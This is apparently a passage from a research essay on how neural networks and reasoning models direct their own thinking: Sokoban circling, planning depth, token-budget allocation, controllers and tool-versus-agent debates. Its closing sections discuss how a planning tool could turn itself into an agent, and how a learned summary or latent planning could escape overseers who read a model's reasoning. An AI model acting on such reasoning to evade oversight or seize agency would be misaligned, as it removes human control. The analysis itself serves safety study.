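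Extra time improves this plan. Six idle steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the plan became longer and more accurate during those steps. On levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. With the extra time, it avoided this greedy push and chose one that kept the rest of the level solvable.

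### Walking in circles to gain time

The network has no idle move of its own. On some levels, though, the player walks in a circle without touching a box and ends up where it started. This looks like a mistake, because every step loses 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circles gave the network time to finish its plan, since it does another round of computation at every step. They tested this in several ways:

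- They compared the plan at the start of a circle with plans at the same point in other levels. Its accuracy score was 51, compared with 68 elsewhere. During circles, the plan then improved 60% faster per step.
- They forced the network to idle for six steps at the start of each level. About 75% of the early circles disappeared.
- They waited until the network was about to walk in a circle and made it idle for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 moves were the same as they would have been after the circle.
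- They trained new networks that could choose to idle, at a lower penalty than for moving. These networks idled in place of much of the circling, and the total number of steps spent on either stayed roughly constant.

The new networks are the most convincing evidence because they show that training favoured the delay rather than the walking. A few circles are probably accidents, since some remained even when idling was penalised less than walking.

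Circling is a metalevel act because it leaves every box where it was and changes only the network's memory. Its only benefit is more computation, and each step loses 0.1 points. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so six extra steps are worth taking if they raise the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points, and are wasted if the network would have finished anyway. The network tends to circle when its plan is poor. It was trained only on the game's rewards, with no reward for circling and no measure of how good its plan was, but it still learned a rule linking the state of its thinking to the choice between thinking and acting.

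This is good evidence for the amortisation view, although it concerns only the lowest grade of self-direction, choosing how long to think. The network may estimate what several more steps of thinking would achieve, or it may have learned only to walk around when its plan is incomplete. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and the second, simpler one would account for all the results.

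Most of the benefit of forced idling appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit later plateaued on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network got better at deciding for itself when to think. The decline also fits Hanna and Corrado's theorem, in which better immediate responses gradually replace thinking where the network can learn such responses.

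### Whether the network searches

Taufeeque and colleagues saw the network drop one plan for another but found no sign that it held several plans at once and compared them. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and the amount of idling a level required did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

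Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same type of network and came to a different view. They saw plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, in several parts of the board at once, and they describe this as a parallel search from both ends. In one level, the network began to plan a shorter route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Their interventions confirmed that the plans affect play, but their case that the network evaluates plans rests mostly on examples like this one.

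A later study traced the process in the network's weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plan in what amounts to a set of maps, each for one direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. When the researchers repeatedly erased the memory held in these maps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other parts of the memory lowered it by only 10.5%. The network builds a plan like this:

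1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends each path by a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It favours straight lines and tends to turn only when it cannot go straight on.
3. It puts negative values on walls and other obstacles, which stop a path from going through them.
4. If a path runs into an obstacle, the negative values spread back along it and erase it. Another path can then take its place.
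5. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The last step is the comparison the earlier study did not find. In one test level, a box could reach its target by two equally good routes. Both appeared in the maps immediately, and within two steps the slightly stronger one eliminated the other. Cutting the connections through which the routes suppress each other left both in place.

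So the network does generate alternatives and choose between them, but its way of evaluating them is crude. The values in the maps do not fall as a route gets longer, even though every step loses points. Short routes usually win simply because they connect a box to a target sooner. That makes the choice more like a race than a comparison of scores. It often leads to the same decision as a proper search would, without the network having to calculate what any route is worth. (The researchers go further and call the network an optimiser with a learned objective of its own, a claim that bears on the line between tools and agents.)

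The depth of this process is harder to determine. The network extends paths all over the board at the same time, and many of the steps just continue in a straight line. The length of a 50-step plan therefore overstates how many choices went into it.

The plans are also limited in length. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced the network's output stage so that it could play on larger boards than it had trained on. It solved 64 of 484 larger levels from a standard collection. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed on wider ones, however long it idled. In the 2025 study, strengthening the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 enabled the network to solve a level 40 squares wide, so the learned method could evidently go further than training had tuned it to.

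### How deep language models can plan in a single pass

The Sokoban network can improve its plan from one step to the next because its memory carries over. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which suggests that its latent planning, the planning done in activations rather than in written text, should have a limit. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger sceptical argument that a system which takes constant time per token cannot be reasoning in a principled way by itself. That seems too strong, since a fixed amount of time still allows a fixed amount of planning.

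Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured that limit with star graphs, in which several branches of equal length spread out from a starting point. Suppose one branch goes from A to B, C and D, and another from A to E, F and G. The model sees the list of connections and has to name the first point after A on the path to G. Nothing near A distinguishes the branches, so the model has to trace the path back from G through F to E. Longer branches require more steps, and the model has to complete them all before it writes its answer.

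Each model trained on graphs of only one depth and learned only from the final answer. Some models could not be fine-tuned, so the researchers tested GPT-5.4 through prompts alone, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
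| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous because a model counted as planning at a given depth if it did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, even by a small margin. Larger models performed much better on graphs with many branches, but the enormous increase in size from the small transformer to GPT-4o added only two steps of depth.

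The difficulty seems to lie more in learning the method than in carrying it out. Models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Yet the best models trained on shallower graphs could solve some graphs of depth eight without further training. So the networks could carry out eight steps, but training directly at that depth did not teach them the method.

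As in the two-option example, a method that traces five connections of a six-step path still has to guess the answer, so training does not reward it for getting most of the way. A mixture of short and long paths avoids this, because training can reward a method that works on short paths and then extend it. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which small transformers trained on such a mixture learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the training problems, and proponents of the shallow view cannot treat seven or eight steps as a limit set by the architecture.

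Execution also has limits. On graphs deeper than those it was trained on, 95% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's errors were points on the correct branch but too far along it. The model had worked backwards from the target and run out of steps before reaching the start.

In these experiments, Xu and colleagues trained models only with next-token prediction, teaching them to output the correct answer. They avoided reinforcement learning because it normally lets a model write out its intermediate steps. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what a reasoning model learns from outcome reward on long chains of thought, but better evidence about what such a model can work out between one written token and the next.

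### Rhymes planned in advance

Star graphs are artificial, and a model might plan further ahead in tasks that resemble its training data. Poetry is a convenient test because the end of one line restricts the end of the next. In 2025, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". According to Maar and colleagues, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and its activations at the line break represented "rabbit" before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead.

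There, the model chose a different last word and also dropped the comparison that led up to "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen, and Maar and colleagues, call these two effects forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an early representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that the planned word fits. This is closer to what people usually mean by planning, because it involves choosing steps that lead to a goal.

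The experiment used a few examples and one proprietary model, so it left open how common such planning is. Hanna and Ameisen looked for it in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when it should. Before writing the article, this model had active features (patterns of activation that stand for a concept) for "accountant". Switching them off made "an" less likely. When smaller models got the article wrong, amplifying the same kind of feature often corrected it.

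Couplets were harder. The larger models usually found a rhyme, and changing their rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme at the end of the second. But the words in between fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models mostly wrote the second line with little regard to its ending, then retrieved the rhyme from the first line as the end approached. The 14-billion-parameter model did sometimes plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

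Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, then added it at a single point near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in the next line and often the words before it. Gemma2 9B, for example, wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "light". They also removed the first line and the last word of each couplet and had the models fill in the missing word. All the models supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line must have contained some preparation for it. They call this kind of planning universal.

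The two results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues count any preparation above chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen looked for a clear advantage after an intervention. Hanna and Ameisen also missed some of the relevant features because their automatic method for finding them had only moderate recall, which would have weakened their interventions. Open models probably do plan backward, but only slightly.

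Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes can be misleading evidence of planning. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the larger models of all three families they tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. The table compares how often the models switched to the new rhyme after this replacement and after one at the last word of the first line.

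| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break, and five attention heads (components that copy information between positions) did most of the copying to that position. The other models took the rhyme from the last word whenever they needed it. That is weak evidence of planning, because replacing the activations at "fright" with those at "fear" is largely the same as giving the model a different word to rhyme with. The same doubt applies to steering at the last word, so changes to the middle of the line are the more informative part of the findings by Maar and colleagues.

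Even the clearest cases involve little depth. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, but the model only has to choose one word and write a line that leads to it. The experiments don't require it to compare several sequences of steps, so they show planning but not search.

### Depth through text

Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the limit on depth. Xu and colleagues also trained models to write the path from the target back to the start before answering. After only 20 training updates, these models solved graphs that required 20 steps, the most tested. A model that writes down each point has to find only one more connection in the next pass, so it can solve a deep problem as a long series of shallow ones. Circling helps the Sokoban network in a similar way, by letting it run the same few layers again on a plan it has already begun.

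The researchers taught the models this written strategy, so the result shows that text makes a deep method easy to carry out, not that a model would discover one. Discovery may be easier for reasoning models than it was for the models in the star-graph experiments, because developers usually train reasoning models on problems of varied difficulty. A method that earns reward on short problems can then be extended to long ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest another reason. In next-token prediction, the training text supplies the right word even when the model has failed to prepare for it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so poor planning harms what it writes later, which may put more pressure on it to plan. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the same model's latent planning before and after such training.

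These experiments tested object-level plans, such as a route for a box or a path through a graph. But a model that compares possible lines of thought before choosing one needs the same ability to follow a sequence of steps to its end. If the star-graph results carry over, the language models tested could do this silently for perhaps seven or eight steps. To go further, they would have to write the comparison down, where people who supervise them by reading their reasoning could see it, or rely on a rule from training that makes the comparison unnecessary, as the 103-byte table does in the two-option example. A low limit on latent planning is therefore evidence against deep deliberation within a single pass, but it does not rule out a deep metalevel policy.

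## How well reasoning models divide their effort

Researchers can judge a reasoning model's metalevel policy by what it achieves with a limited amount of thinking, even without knowing what happens inside the model. A single question with a generous budget is a poor test because the model can waste tokens and still answer correctly. When several questions share one budget, tokens used on one question are unavailable for the others, so poor choices lower the score.

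### An exam with one budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of this kind. Each exam has 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, each worth a stated number of points, and a single budget of reasoning tokens. The model sees the whole exam at once and can take the questions in any order, skip some and come back to others. When its reasoning ends, the researchers ask for its final answers in a separate turn, which doesn't count towards the budget.

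Five of the models, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and three Qwen3 models, have 7 to 32 billion parameters. The other two, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, are stronger. The researchers assembled 50 exams of each length and reused them with different question orders and point values to isolate the effect of each change. The models refer to questions by number as they work, so the text between one number and the next shows roughly how many tokens each question received, and when.

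The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row covers only the five smaller models. In that row, a question counts as attempted if the model wrote at least 200 tokens about it or worked on it at two separate points.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving order and printed order | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
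| Tokens and printed order | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Share of questions attempted | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly answered the questions in order and ran short of tokens before the end. The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how many tokens it received. Harder questions received more tokens, but this pattern was weaker in longer exams. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models react to difficulty while working on a question and do not plan for it. The weaker pattern is ambiguous by itself, since a sensible student with too little time would also skip the hardest questions.

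A more direct measure compares the questions a model attempted with the ones it should have attempted. The researchers had each model answer every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They divided each question's points by the tokens the model had used, and set the value to zero if the answer was wrong. In exams with ten questions and randomly assigned points, 59% of the attempted questions were among the best by this measure, the same share that random choice would give. 76% of the attempted questions were among the earliest on the page.

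On average, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the model had got wrong in the separate attempt. This share ranged from 51% for the smallest model to 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro, but stronger models fail fewer questions, so the difference may not reflect better choices. One failed attempt doesn't prove that a question is beyond a model, and one successful attempt gives only a rough estimate of how many tokens the question needs. These measurement errors would make even good choices look somewhat random, but they wouldn't make a model appear to favour questions near the top of the page.

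Advice in the prompt helped only a little. When told that questions differ in difficulty and that they should plan their token use, the five smaller models attempted 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%. They still worked in nearly the same order, and the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. So they spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to better questions.

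The researchers also gave the easiest questions the most points and printed the hardest questions first. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than on the same exams in the opposite order, because they still tended to begin at the top. The smaller models mostly lost little or nothing. Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker models, tended to start with the later questions (a correlation of −0.25 with the printed order), and its score held up. When all questions had equal points, it weakly followed the printed order (0.26), so it had evidently adapted to the points.

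In a final comparison, the researchers split the budget equally and gave the models one question at a time. On five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 points higher when they divided the budget themselves. On 20-question exams, all seven models did worse dividing it themselves, by 5 points on average. Some of that loss may come from the distraction of having 20 questions in one prompt.

### Gains that take no hard calculation

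The exam is a version of the knapsack problem behind Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness proof, with tokens as weights and points as values. Intractability doesn't explain the poor results, though, because 20 questions allow only about a million selections, and an ordinary computer can check them all almost instantly. A model could easily find the best selection if it knew how many tokens each question would take and whether it would succeed, but estimating these is difficult.

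A model can use the points without estimating anything. Suppose 20 questions carry random points from 1 to 15, unrelated to difficulty, and the model has time for eight. The first eight on the page are worth 8 points each on average, while the eight most valuable are worth about 12. If the model is equally likely to solve either set, sorting the questions by points and answering the top eight raises its expected score by half. Sorting 20 numbers is easy, so intractability doesn't explain a model's failure to do this.

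The exam therefore supports the shallow view's conclusion better than its argument. The models mostly kept to a fixed habit of answering questions in page order, even when this lost them points. But their training is a more likely cause than intractability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, practised on one question at a time, with a separate token limit for each attempt. It could never gain anything by saving tokens for another question, so outcome reward gave it no incentive to learn to do so.

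### Plans made before any work

Perhaps models choose badly because they get absorbed in whichever question they are working on. If so, they should do better when they plan first. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested this with 20 models, some of them both with and without extended reasoning, on problems in mathematics, science, programming and other expert subjects:

1. The model attempts each problem separately. The researchers record whether it was right and how many tokens it used.
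2. It then sees a pool of about 30 problems, with a budget of half the tokens it used on them in total.
3. It writes an ordered list of the problems to attempt and the number of tokens for each.
4. The researchers work out what the plan would have earned according to their records.

They score each plan in two ways. Under advisory scoring, every problem on the list uses the tokens it used in the first step, and only the total budget matters. Under binding scoring, a problem earns its point only if the plan gave it at least that many tokens, and the whole allocation is gone either way. If $V$ is the number of points the plan earns, its efficiency is

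$$\eta = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

where $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for problems in random order, and $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the most anyone could earn with full knowledge of the records. Average efficiency was 0.10 with advisory scoring and −0.60 with binding scoring. The plans missed about half of the available points in the first case and 88% in the second.

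The negative figure exaggerates how poor the plans are, because the random orderings never have to guess how many tokens a problem needs. A plan that allows 4,900 tokens for a problem that took 5,000 earns nothing for it, though a model that had been told its limit might have finished in time. The prompt also asks for an estimate of the tokens required without warning that a slightly low one earns nothing. The advisory result doesn't have these problems, but it is still barely better than a random order.

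Here too, the models missed easy gains. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each plan's problems, order and total budget, but divided the budget equally among the problems. This closed 57% of the gap between binding and advisory scoring. Poor judgement about which problems are solvable can't be the main cause, because binding efficiency was still negative in 66 of 71 cases when the pools contained only problems that the model had already solved.

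Extended reasoning did help models recognise questions that have no answer. Across ten models, the average share of such questions left out of the plan rose from 26% to 47%. It had no consistent effect on the quality of the plans overall, even though it generally made the models better at solving the problems. The skill of dividing effort is evidently separate from the skill of answering questions, at least in models of this size. (The closed models in the test were small ones: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini.)

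### Overthinking, switching and wandering

Models also misjudge how much thinking a single question needs. In *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, Ha, Pu and colleagues (2025) attribute overthinking to a lack of self-monitoring, where a model keeps checking a conclusion that is already reliable. To train monitoring separately from reasoning, they had a larger model add a short assessment of the work so far, and a recommendation about whether to continue, wherever a model's chain of thought reached a word such as "wait". They fine-tuned smaller models on these texts, then used reinforcement learning to improve only the added passages.

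On five sets of mathematics problems, this raised the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 76.0% to 79.8% and cut its output from 7,316 tokens to 3,864. Almost half of the model's original reasoning was therefore unnecessary. The larger model's assessments may also have taught it some mathematics, so better control might not explain the whole gain in accuracy.

Premature switching, the opposite fault, is harder to study. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) saw models drop a promising approach halfway and start on something unrelated, but they did not find a reliable way to measure this. This is difficult because leaving a line of thought is a mistake only if continuing would have been more useful than what the model did instead, and the transcript doesn't show where continuing would have led.

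They did measure whether models explore systematically. Suppose a problem requires $d$ decisions in a row and has $m$ solutions, and a model that wanders has a probability $q$ of keeping the right branch open at each decision. In their simplified model, its chance of finding a solution is

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With ten solutions and $q = 0.9$, the chance is over 99.9% for five decisions, 77% for 20 and 6% for 50. A wandering model can therefore look flawless on short problems and fail on long ones, so a high score on an easy benchmark is weak evidence of how it searches.

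In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues asked six models to write out every distinct ordering of a list that contained repeated items. All six, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a smaller share of the orderings as the total number grew. In other tasks, models lost track of what they had done. One model, asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 three times and got 19 each time. Another cycled through the same ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

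These models are from early 2025 or before, and far better ones have since replaced them. Listing orderings also tests bookkeeping more than choice, because a model could do it perfectly by following a fixed rule such as alphabetical order. The experiment shows that these models lacked a reliable fixed procedure, which is a different weakness from being unable to look ahead.

### Training a model to divide a budget

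If models divide a budget badly because they have never practised, practice should help. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It faced three mathematics problems at a time, in a fixed order, with 1,024 tokens for all three. The training had two stages:

1. Fine-tuning taught the model to begin each problem by predicting whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more. If it expected to fail, it could skip the problem.
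2. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for every right answer that came with a correct prediction of length.

The researchers also trained a version without predictions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. The table shows the average number of right answers out of three when harder problems came early in the sequence.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
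| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Reward for right answers only | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| Both stages, with predictions | 1.12 | 0.93 |

The version rewarded only for right answers did as well as the one that made predictions when it had the budget it had practised on. The amortisation view would lead us to expect this, since it holds that outcome reward is enough to improve how a model uses a budget shared by all the training problems. But when the researchers halved the budget, this version lost more than half of its score, while the other lost only a sixth. Learning to predict how much of the budget it would use made the model much more adaptable, which deep self-direction requires.

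Some of the improvement came from shorter solutions rather than better choices. Even with the easiest problems first, the fully trained model got 1.08 problems right with 512 tokens, compared with 0.55 for the original. The drop in score when the harder problems came early is a better measure of each model's choices. The original lost 73% of its easy-first score, and the trained model lost 14%.

The policy also carried over to exams with four or five problems and to budgets of up to 4,096 tokens. With five problems in mixed order and a budget of 1,024 tokens, the score rose from 16% to 41%. However, all the mathematics problems came from three sources of very different difficulty, ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. A model this small can seldom solve AIME problems, so it could do well by learning to skip anything that looks like one. Zhao and colleagues got similar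 gains from multiple-choice questions and programming, but they adapted the method to each, so these results don't show that a policy learned in one subject works in another.

### Adding a controller

Researchers can add a separate controller to a model instead of retraining it. Any gain roughly indicates how much the model's own policy could be improved.

*MetaCtrl* adds a 4-billion-parameter controller that reads the reasoning model's chain of thought as it grows. At the end of a paragraph, the controller can let the reasoning continue, encourage a more concise style, tell the model to keep only the necessary steps, or have it conclude. The controller was trained on an outcome reward with a bonus for shorter correct answers, while the reasoning model stayed unchanged. Across seven benchmarks, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.7 points and shortened its output by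 53%. Without further training, the same controller raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.9 points and halved its output, which suggests that different reasoning models waste effort in similar ways.

Larger models did not make good controllers without training. On one year's AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 50.0% of the problems by itself and 56.7% with the trained controller. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller, it solved only 30.0%, because Luna often shortened the reasoning on difficult problems. The trained controller had a similar fault at first. On the hardest problems in another set, it let the reasoning continue unchanged only 0.6% of the time before training and 77% of the time afterwards. The comparison suggests that good control requires training and doesn't simply come with general ability, although supervising a weaker model's thinking is not the same as directing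 one's own.

A controller can also estimate the value of computation explicitly. Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, attached a small forecaster to reasoning models. From the question and the reasoning so far, it predicts the probability $p$ of a right answer after $t$ more tokens, for many values of $t$. If each token costs $\lambda$, a stretch of $t$ tokens gets the score

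$$g = 1 - \frac{\lambda t}{p}$$

The system continues as long as some stretch scores higher than the estimated value of its best answer so far. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.00002, and the best answer so far has a 70% chance of being right. If another 1,000 tokens would give only a 5% chance of a right answer, that stretch scores 0.6 and isn't worthwhile. If 4,000 tokens would give a 50% chance, that stretch scores 0.84 and the system should continue, much as in the two-option example. The forecaster finds the longer stretch without working through all the ways it might unfold, because it learned from past attempts how such stretches tend to turn out.

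On four sets of mathematics problems, using a forecaster to decide when to stop thinking reduced computation by up to 26% compared with fixed cut-offs, with the same accuracy. When the system could also choose among Qwen3 models of different sizes, its best accuracy was 1.7 points higher than the largest model's alone. Because the forecaster is a small addition to an otherwise unchanged model, the model probably already represents a good deal about whether more thinking will help but makes only partial use of it.

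Most of this evidence comes from small models, but *Thinking Before Thinking* tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much stronger. Its Meta-Reasoning Agent uses the same model for the workers, which attempt the task, and the controller, which decides what they should do next. In each cycle, the controller assesses what the run has established, proposes next steps without access to the remaining budget, and then weighs them against that budget. It sends the chosen work to the workers with any earlier results they will need.

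The researchers compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with a simpler agent that had the same workers but chose each step in a single model call that included the whole history. Both could use up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. The other benchmarks are olympiad proofs, visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) and problems with long chains of individually easy steps (LongCoT-mini). Each cell shows the simpler agent's score in per cent, followed by the Meta-Reasoning Agent's.

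| Model | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Several of these gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, but all 12 are in the same direction. The effect of a larger budget is more informative. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, raising the limit from 400 calls to 1,200 increased the Meta-Reasoning Agent's score from 64.1% to 71.5%. The simpler agent stopped early, using only 18% of the larger limit, and its score stayed near 64%. It also gained little when it did make more calls. With Opus 4.8, it doubled its calls over the same range but improved by less than three points.

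Controlling effort can also hurt performance. With the smallest ProgramBench budget, the Meta-Reasoning Agent based on Opus 4.8 scored 56.6%, six points below the simpler agent, because deliberation used up calls that the workers needed. This is a practical example of the regress that Lin described. On chess problems, the extra checking sometimes led the agent to abandon a correct answer.

The explicit process made the models better judges of their own work in some settings. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence in a proof it had just written, it rated a correct proof above a faulty one only 55% of the time, close to chance. When the same model assessed the proofs as controller, the figure was 88%. The model already had the ability, but didn't use it well until it was given a separate step for assessment. The researchers changed the stages, the memory and the form of the history together,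 so it isn't clear which of these mattered. The gains therefore reflect both the control that the models leave unused by default and the direction that the designers added.

### Unfamiliar games and long projects

The strongest evidence that models can direct themselves comes from tasks with no instructions. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar, game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The agent scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%.

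By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. An agent that only followed fixed habits would be unlikely to do this well, because the test requires it to decide what to find out next and when it knows enough to act. However, the score counts actions, not tokens, so a model can think at length before each move without losing points. The test is therefore a better measure of what models choose to explore than of how efficiently they think.

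Both setups used the same model, so the 30-point gap between them came from the arrangement around it. How much this shows about self-direction depends on what the adaptation did. If it only preserved the model's notes from one step to the next, it removed an obstacle and left the choices to the model. If it included instructions on when to explore or which possibilities to compare, people supplied part of the metalevel policy, as OpenAI's staff did when they told GPT-5.6 Sol to work for at least eight hours. The 70.3% result is the safer measure of what the model does by itself, and it is already far above 1%.

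Agents now also complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. A year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% on the same test for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

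Projects like these involve a long series of choices about what to try, what to check and what to leave alone. An agent that consistently chose as badly as the models in the shared-budget exam would probably waste too much effort to finish many of them. But an agent with a large budget can waste a lot of effort and still finish, and a supervising engineer can redirect it when it goes wrong. Success on a long project therefore shows that a model's control is good enough for the resources it had, but doesn't show that it would divide a tight budget well.

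Nobody appears to have tested the leading closed models of late 2026 on an exam whose questions share one budget. The closest evidence is the comparison with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models have already surpassed all three. The newer models may no longer work through questions in the order given, especially if developers now train models on long projects where many tasks share a budget. They may also still do so without anyone having noticed, because most benchmarks still give each question its own budget.

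## What each view implies for the difference between tools and agents

Karnofsky's distinction works only if programmers can separate his first step, working out which action scores best, from his second, displaying or executing that action. How the program directs its own thinking partly determines whether they can. Neither Karnofsky nor Branwen discussed this in terms of shallow and deep self-direction, so the next two conditionals are reconstructions.

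If self-direction is shallow, a system that manages its own computation can still be a tool. Suppose a route planner compares roads for another half second because two routes have nearly equal scores. Its programmers know the rule that makes it continue, and the extra computation only improves its list of routes. Karnofsky thought that describing this kind of program as "wanting" something was a category error, and it is still an error if the program has a rule for when to stop computing.

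If self-direction is deep and learned, the first step is itself a chain of actions that training has favoured for their results. Developers can still withhold the second step by letting the model output only text, as DeepSeek did with R1. But they no longer know that the first step only scores options on some parameter P, because they didn't write the scoring procedure. The same learned policy also writes the summary, so it affects which alternatives the user sees. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the downside that matters to people. Showing the user a summary therefore protects them less than it would if programmers had written the first step.

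### Deep thinking without agency, and agency without thinking

A system can control its own computation in depth without being an agent in the world. A chess engine can direct a search through millions of positions and have no objective outside the game. By Karnofsky's definition, the engine is a tool if a person moves the pieces and an agent if it moves them with a robot arm, although the search is identical.

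A system can also act on its own without deep control over its thinking. A thermostat switches on a boiler without weighing options. In the comments on *Tools want to become agents*, a reader compares high-frequency trading programs to a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens a door. Such programs move a lot of money, but they mostly follow simple instructions very fast.

The post argues that thinking could lead to agency by another route. A planning tool looks for the plan that makes the best use of its owner's resources, and the tool is one of those resources. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not propose an agent that never stops. The post's author replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't restrict what the plan contains, but admitted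 that the real question was how far this toy example generalises. The argument requires that the tool count itself among the available resources, which a chess engine does not do, and that a person accept the plan.

### Training that mixes thinking with acting

Training could connect deep thinking to action more directly. Suppose a model learns from tasks that mix calculations, web queries, running code and delegating work to a helper agent. Outcome reward does not distinguish between these steps. In the two-option example, the best policy would be the same if each simulation of B were a paid query to an external server. A model that has learned to run an unpromising computation because of what it makes possible could learn to take an unpromising action for the same reason.

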